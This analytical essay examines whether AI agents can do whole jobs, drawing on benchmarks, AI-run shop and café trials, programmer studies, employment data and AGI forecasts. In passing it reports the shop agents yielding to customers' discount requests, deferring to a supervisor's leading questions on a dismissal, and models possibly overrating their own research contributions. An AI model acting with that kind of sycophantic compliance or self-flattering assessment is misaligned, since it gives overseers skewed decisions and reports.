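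The available counts of failures also do little to explain why agents fail. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* reports that in October 2025, 45.6% of failed submissions were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt files, and 14.8% were inconsistent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one project could fail in several ways. These categories describe the flaws in the deliverables but not their causes. A truncated video, for example, could mean that the agent forgot the required length, ran out of budget or used a tool that makes only short clips.

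In one of Scale AI's examples, the agent was supposed to change the cut of a diamond in a client's picture of a ring. It ignored the file and submitted two new pictures, in which the rings did not match each other. Scale AI counts this as poor quality, failure to follow the brief and inconsistency, but does not explain why the agent ignored the picture. The agent may never have opened the file, which a better model would fix, or its image tool may have been unable to edit the picture, which would call for a better tool.

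By July 2026, in what appears to be the same project, Fable 5 produced a proper three-dimensional ring with the new stone, though a client would still not have accepted it as finished. It did this without being able to learn from earlier clients. But it was a newer model with better software and a larger budget, so the comparison does not show which of these made the difference. Researchers could find out by repeating the roughly 141 projects that Fable 5.2 failed with one change at a time: a fuller record of the agent's earlier work on the project, better tools, or a newer model in the same set-up.

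### Months of service, colleagues and responsibility

The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to clients, such as customer service and tutoring, and work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions make the test practical and fair, but they remove much of what an employee does. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 article in the newsletter One Useful Thing, calls the model "almost" AGI in tasks done at a computer and adds that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

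In the same article, the writer also tested Fable 5.2 on a longer task. He told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives about planned park and water projects before the bidding starts. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments and produced the first issues, a marketing plan and prices. This is an impressive start, but the harder part comes later, when a subscriber complains about a missed project or a city changes how it publishes its agendas. We can judge how well Fable handled such problems only once the year's income is known.

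Instructions also change during real work. A freelancer's client may see the first draft of a ring and decide that the band should be thinner. The brief stays the same in the Remote Labor Index, but OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who can supply missing information or give permission. This tests whether an agent asks when it should, though not whether it can work with a person whose wishes are vague or inconsistent. Mowshowitz finds a related weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he says solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do.

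Someone also has to answer for the result. If an agent passes 41% of projects, an employer does not know in advance which ones will pass, so a person has to check them all. Upwork ran a similar test on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* considers the number of jobs the agents finished less useful than the work people must do to get them to finish. Some newer tests come closer to an employer's needs. A test of legal work described by IBTimes UK gives zero to any submission with an invented citation, and on a spreadsheet test, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly in all five attempts. A law firm could reduce its checking only if such figures came much closer to 100%, because it remains liable for the mistakes.

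Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind argued in October 2026 that AI's economic effect depends on coordination, which tests of a single agent do not measure. For example, an insurance claim might take ten working days to settle but need only six hours of work. It would spend the rest of the time waiting for a repair shop's estimate, an assessor's visit or a manager's approval. An agent that did all six hours of work in a few minutes would save the insurer wages but shorten the customer's wait by less than a day.

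One objection is that offices need so much coordination partly because each employee can do only a few things. If a single agent could assess the damage, check the policy and authorise the payment, several of the handovers would disappear. However, the insurer would first have to let the agent authorise payments, and the repair shop would still need to send its estimate. Agents that score highly when working alone could therefore still have a small economic effect, and agents with moderate scores could have a large one if firms reorganised around what agents do well.

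The coordination argument also doesn't show whether scaling can give models the missing ability. Working with others may be a skill that models can learn through RL, like programming, or it may depend on remembering colleagues and past agreements for months. Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities by testing agents that work with people, with and without the agents' memory, as proposed for the invoice agent.

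## Observation of AI at work in firms

A few companies have let a language model run a small business for months, longer than any benchmark keeps an agent in the same job. These trials show whether an agent can apply a decision it made weeks earlier. Most firms give AI much narrower work, so studies of those firms mainly measure how much a tool helps people who remain in charge.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

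Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The shop's full history would not have fitted in the context window, so the agent had a tool for keeping notes, such as the current balance and expected cash flow.

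The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

An employee questioned Claudius's 25% staff discount, since 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and, after more discussion, announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. If Claudius did not record the decision in its notes, or did not look it up, a better memory system would help. If it had the decision in its context window and still gave in to the next customer, the problem is judgement. Anthropic suspected both kinds of cause, as it called learning and memory substantial challenges and thought that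 training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that results were much better and weeks with a loss became rare with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and better software. The agent now had a database of customers and orders, a web browser, a way to set reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.

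One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check both the price and the delivery date with its research tools before quoting either. Prices rose and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory.

A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and free gifts by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop just as much. The chief executive refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

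Most of the remaining errors had little to do with memory. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. After a report of theft, Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted. In each case, the agent had access to the relevant conversation.

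Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system, and that business finished more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The reporters were trying to trick the agent, as many of Anthropic's staff had done, so an ordinary shop would be easier for it to run. An accounts department might not be easier, because criminals try to trick accounts staff too.

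Comparing the two phases cannot show whether scaling or scaffolding caused the difference in results, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, and Anthropic's staff had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

### A shop and a café with human employees

Andon Labs has since run larger trials. In April 2026, it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and gifts. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock, advertised the jobs, interviewed the applicants and managed the people it hired. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and helped with the lease and permits. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna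 got the shop ready in time but scheduled no one to work on opening day, then found an employee who could come in at the last minute.

The best-documented failure concerns an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI store manager, had written an attendance policy soon after the store opened, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes months of warnings and extra training during which Luna never applied it. *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, Mint's summary of a TIME report, explains that the staff handbook had disappeared from Luna's limited working memory. Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its stored memory for its policies and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after an Andon Labs staff member asked again, in a way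 that co-founder Lukas Petersson admits was leading.

The policy had apparently survived in the external store, since a search was enough to retrieve it, but the agent failed to search for it when it was needed. An agent can't tell from an employee's message about running late that it once wrote a rule about lateness. Software could fix this particular case by comparing the attendance record with the policy every week, but somebody would first have to foresee the problem.

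A better memory might not have stopped Luna, the AI agent running the shop, from being too lenient with its staff. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna excused all 27 late arrivals and approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the problem continued in July, when Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue".

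Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal with seven leading models. The lab says most models would have made the same decision as Luna, which was using Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, in a post reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. This agreement is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that tends to agree with people may be lenient when an employee apologises and strict when a supervisor hints at dismissal. That tendency probably comes from how developers train the models, so different rewards in RL could change it without a larger model or a new architecture. Petersson told TIME that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless, which he does not think is entirely good news.

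The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. Entrepreneur puts the loss at $62,000, apparently confusing the money lost with the money left. The drop of about $38,800 is close to five months' rent, $37,500. If the rent comes out of this account, sales have covered nearly all the other costs paid from it, which would be a respectable start for a new shop. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had predicted a profit within three months, though the founders thought this unlikely. Judging the agent by its profits would require a comparison with a human manager running a similar shop on the same budget.

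A café in Stockholm provides a clearer example of forgetting. Andon Labs gave an agent based on Google's Gemini about $21,000 to run the café from mid-April 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within a month the café had taken $5,700 in sales and used more than $16,000 of the budget, some of it on one-off setup costs. The agent ordered 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs says the agent forgot old orders once they dropped out of its context window.

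A list of stock and open orders would prevent most of this, as the inventory system did for Claudius. The lack of a list does not explain why the café's agent ordered canned tomatoes, which no dish on the menu used. The agent did well at tasks with a single result, such as obtaining a permit for outdoor seating, but badly at ordering bread, where each day's decision depends on the days before.

The trials cover a few small businesses supervised by one company, whose staff regularly steer the agents. One of Luna's employees also told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss". The trials still show that forgetting causes losses in long-running work. They support both sides of the dispute over external memory, since records and procedures repaired many errors, but people usually had to work out which ones the agent needed.

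### The AI companies' own research

If agents could already do whole jobs, the companies that build them would probably be the first to know. Their staff have the newest models, large computing budgets and a strong interest in using both. Slow adoption is therefore a poor explanation for the work that people still do there.

*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that over half of OpenAI's agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. In October, the agents' success rate on such tasks was 35%. If the share needing intervention had not changed by then, and both figures count successes in the same way, the agents completed fewer than 18% of these tasks unaided.

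A researcher who intervenes may be correcting a mistake, supplying a fact that the agent could not have known, or approving a step that company rules do not let an agent take alone. Only the first clearly indicates a lack of ability. If OpenAI published the number of interventions of each kind, outsiders would learn more about the gap than they can from the total.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may overrate contributions like its own.

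The rise is still too large to dismiss. It happened without any public sign that Claude had begun to learn by updating its weights during use, so much research work evidently doesn't require that. But AI research suits agents unusually well, because much of it is code, experiments give quick feedback, and the people supervising the agents know how to build better tools for them. An insurance company using the same model would probably see a lower share.

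### Experiments and statistics on programmers

Programming is also where researchers have the best evidence from outside the AI companies. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial conducted for METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

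Because of the random assignment, AI probably caused the delay, but this finding applies only to those people, projects and tools, and the tools are now far out of date. The error in the programmers' estimates may be the more lasting result. Employees surveyed about how much time AI saves them could be wrong even about whether it saves them any.

In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less time, and that interval also included zero. The trial has become hard to repeat because programmers do not want to do some tasks without AI, and many participants admitted to holding such tasks back. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger than the trial found.

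A faster programmer does not necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A simple formula shows how this can happen. If writing code makes up a share f of the work behind a release and becomes s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of

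1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A rise of 180% means that s is 2.8. For output to rise by a factor of 1.3, f must then be about 36%. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by a factor of only about 1.6, because the other 64% of the work would remain. That work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with users. The calculation applies the largest measured increase to everyone, so it is only an illustration.

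The study cannot show why the rest of the work is slower to change. Models might be bad at review, or firms might insist that a person does it. The flat downloads suggest another limit, which is that customers may not want much more software of the kind that is now easy to write.

### Statistics on firms and jobs

Most of the economy uses AI too little to test what models can do. According to the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to August 2026. The other 78% provide little evidence about whether an agent could do their work, since most have presumably never tried one. The share also counts a firm that uses AI to draft an occasional email the same as one that uses it to handle most of its customer service.

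McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Agents may not be good enough to raise profits, or the companies may still be paying for the changeover. Competition could also force companies to pass the savings on to customers, which would keep profits flat even if the agents worked perfectly. Managers reported these figures themselves, and METR's trial is a reason to be cautious about such reports.

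Employment data avoid the problem of self-reporting. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford began using payroll records to track AI's effect on employment. Their August 2026 update found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

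Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI more easily replaces knowledge from books, which new graduates mainly have, than knowledge from years on the job. That would fit the view that lasting memory is what models lack. But the same gap between junior and senior staff would appear if firms found it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, and other changes in the industries that hire many graduates could explain part of it. In any case, a firm can hire fewer juniors because AI makes its senior staff faster, even if no job is fully automated.

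### Telling missing ability from slow adoption

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) offers one reason why firms might hesitate to use an AI model even if it is good on average. Gans represents all the questions in a field of work as points on a line. The AI model has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the rest, and its estimates are worst in the middle of long gaps between those points.

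A user's question is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one because the long gap covers more of the line. Suppose there are two gaps, 1 and 9 units long. Their average length is 5, but a random question has a 90% chance of landing in the longer one, so the average gap users encounter is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 units long. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points lie at random along the line, the gap around a user's question is on average twice as long as the average gap.

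Scaling adds known points. Doubling their number halves every average, including the average error that users encounter. But the gap around a typical question remains twice the average gap, so users still encounter more error than the model's average quality would lead them to expect. A user who knew where the gaps were could profit from the model by avoiding them, but finding them takes time, and firms may reasonably wait while others do it.

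This model is theoretical, and real tasks do not lie along a line, but it fits METR's repeated runs of a GPT-5 agent, in which success depended mostly on the particular task. It also blurs the distinction between missing ability and slow adoption, because a firm may leave an agent's ability unused only because it cannot tell where that ability ends. If so, a reliable list of the tasks an agent can do should increase its use at once, with no change to the agent itself.

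Other explanations for low automation lead to different predictions:

| Main obstacle | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Missing ability | Firms that give an agent full access and a generous budget still have to correct its work, and similar firms run into the same errors |
| Slow adoption | Early adopters automate far more than similar firms, which later catch up using the same model |
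| Cost | Use rises sharply when the price falls, even if quality stays the same |
| Liability | Firms automate a task where mistakes are cheap but not where they could face a lawsuit, although error rates are equal |
| Need for review | Unchecked work piles up while the number of finished products barely changes |

Firms may review an agent's work because the agent lacks ability or because of liability. If reviewers reject a third of the work, the agent isn't good enough to work alone. If they check a thousand payments and find nothing to correct, the firm could safely check fewer, and the remaining obstacle to full automation is trust or law.

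To help settle the dispute about memory, firms would need to record how often people correct an agent in each month of its service and when its model changes. If the rate fell while the model stayed the same, that would suggest that the agent's notes partly substitute for experience, provided that the work had not become easier and nobody had improved the software. If the rate fell only when a new model arrived, that would favour scaling over stored experience. Andon Market could have provided such a record, but Luna ran on at least two models in its first four months, and its supervisors intervened whenever they thought it necessary.

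## What experts and forecasters expect

In spring 2026, a panel of AI experts gave 2050 as its median date for AI that outperforms excellent professionals at nearly all office work. In November, a well-known group of forecasters expected AI to make the human researchers at AI companies unnecessary during 2027. The two forecasts concern different achievements, and the second group had seen another half a year of progress.

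### Surveys of AI researchers

The survey result most favourable to critics of scaling comes from AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. About 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

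This wording groups together people who disagree sharply. A researcher who expects one more important idea next year would have to answer "unlikely", and so would one who thinks the whole field is on the wrong track. The respondents also answered before any 2026 models existed.

In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers a similar question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Opinion may have shifted since 2025, but the surveys used different samples and questions, and sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way for a group of 103.

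In the same poll, 66% thought that AGI already exists or will exist within five years. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% of them think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is at most five years away. People can therefore doubt that scaling is enough without expecting automation to take decades.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey that produced the 56-year gap between the dates researchers forecast for every task (2042) and every occupation (2098). AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, Portfolio reports. AI Impacts' researchers think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

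The respondents answered in December 2024, and such answers have gone out of date quickly in earlier rounds. The forecast date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the period when the date moved 12 years earlier. The date for every occupation has also moved earlier, from 2116 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* to 2098.

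### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The institute's definition of AGI, which sets a 90th-percentile standard, comes closest to full white-collar automation.

The median expert on the panel gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If this happens at all, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave the same probability and the year 2047.

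The 2050 date therefore does not account for the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That happens around 2057, between 2050 and 2065.

Predicting what a panel will agree on is also different from predicting what AI will be able to do. An expert might expect AGI in 2040 but expect colleagues to dispute it until 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error in how it presented a question about panel agreement, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In the 2026 results, a footnote defines AGI by top human performance instead of the 90th percentile, so the standard is not entirely clear either.

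*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. About half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the median forecast is a poor guide to what any particular expert believes.

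### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, revises the dates it forecasts for AI milestones every few months. One milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using for programming. Another is the "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

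*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast is based on METR's time horizon, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

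METR's tasks are independent, so an agent's score does not depend on what it learned from earlier tasks. Someone who believes that agents need continual learning can account for this in a time-horizon forecast only by requiring a longer horizon or by denying that any horizon is long enough. The table shows a simplified calculation of how much that choice matters. It starts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 80% horizon of 1.5 hours for April 2026 and assumes a constant doubling time and 2,000 working hours per year.

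| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Early 2031 | Late 2029 |
| 3 years | Late 2031 | Spring 2030 |
| 100 years | Early 2034 | Late 2031 |
| No length is enough | No date | No date |

At the faster rate, requiring agents to complete three-year tasks instead of one-year tasks delays the date by only about six months, and requiring hundred-year tasks delays it by a little over two years. The delays are short because the calculation assumes that task length doubles steadily. But the calculation cannot give a date if agents lack an ability that longer tasks do not measure. The actual forecasts are earlier than the dates in the table, presumably because Kokotajlo expects progress to speed up.

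In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged this problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, writing that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and extend the trend. In a hypothetical example, if the uplift is 1.5 today, the next three doublings bring it to 2, 3 and 5.

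The new method accounts better for weak memory, because an agent that keeps forgetting things wastes engineers' time and so lowers the uplift. Extending the trend is still risky because, as with software releases, the work that AI cannot speed up limits the uplift, and early growth would not show where that limit lies. If such work makes up 10% of an engineer's job, the uplift can never exceed a factor of ten.

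The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR's report on the faster progress at Anthropic, in which its researchers attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. By November, all the project's forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

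The 1.7 appears to be METR's twofold speed-up raised to the power of 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for METR's full range of 1.3 to 3. At the lower end, AI would be a useful research aid, but there would be little sign that human researchers are about to become unnecessary.

Naam objects that AI agents' performance on real work does not fit these forecasts. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time within the company grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolating METR's graph would predict. This is a good reason to doubt the forecast dates, though five months of data from one company cannot establish a long-term growth rate.

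Even a superhuman AI researcher could not do every office job. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes systems that fully automate AI research from those that can do all digital tasks. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The AI Futures forecast dates rely on new methods, so they are not forecasts for scaling alone.

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks it might take longer partly because continual learning could be a bottleneck that improvised notes cannot overcome. He sees only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them.

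### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but the same groups have also made shorter-term predictions. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many of these predictions, including Todd's own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with what happened. The olympiad forecasts in the table come from the institute's 2022 tournament (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

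| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI Impacts respondents: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
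| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: no | None so far |

The mathematical problem in the second row is the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians have not yet validated OpenAI's solution. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

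He traces many of his early errors to two causes. At the start of 2025, he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly percentage scores rise when progress is exponential. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress would raise a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%.

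The panel may be repeating an earlier mistake by underestimating how fast models will improve. Its median expert expects models to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. If the horizon doubles every four months from the 3.1 hours measured in May, it will reach eight hours in about six months.

Forecasters were least accurate about mathematics, more accurate about revenue and the use of AI at work, and right about GDP and jobs. Their record is therefore a strong reason to expect further surprises on benchmarks, but a weaker reason to expect agents to replace whole offices soon. It does suggest that 2050 is too late a forecast for the abilities in the institute's definition, unless today's benchmarks do not test the kinds of abilities that will be achieved last.

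*AI 2027* made the opposite error, though a smaller one. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. They chose the measures themselves, but the scenario was specific enough for others to check. It put the largest AI company's revenue too low, at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

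### Predictions by executives and sceptics

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September. Only the prediction that AI would win an olympiad gold medal succeeded. The four that failed were Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete.

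Todd judges the executives less harshly. He thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. The two verdicts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a failure on a list of predictions with deadlines. But the same adjustment would not have corrected Hinton's prediction, which he made years before the current models and which was wrong about a whole occupation.

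Two predictions about office work remain unresolved. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate a large share of entry-level office jobs within a few years, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted in 2026 that AI would soon automate most white-collar tasks. Employment has fallen among young people in jobs exposed to AI, which fits Amodei's warning but could have other causes. Suleyman's prediction looks more doubtful for now, since the best AI agent fails more than half of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

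Sceptics have made bad predictions too. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that AI has since made, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. This mistake is a reason to give less weight to Marcus's confidence on other subjects, but it does not refute his separate complaint about reliability at work.

### Commercial interests and shared evidence

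Executives who predict rapid automation are raising money to build it, and some critics, including LeCun, are raising money for alternatives. Academics have less money at stake, but they usually lack access to unreleased models. The people with the best information tend to have the most to gain from persuading others, and surveys of published researchers include few of them.

METR tried to get around this with an investigation in which four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But METR needs the company's cooperation for such access, and Anthropic justified its redactions by calling the evidence proprietary. Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that the debate needs better and far more concrete evidence.

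Several prominent people moved their forecasts earlier within days of that report. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because much of it rests on one company's estimate, which outsiders cannot check. If that estimate is too high, most of the November forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.
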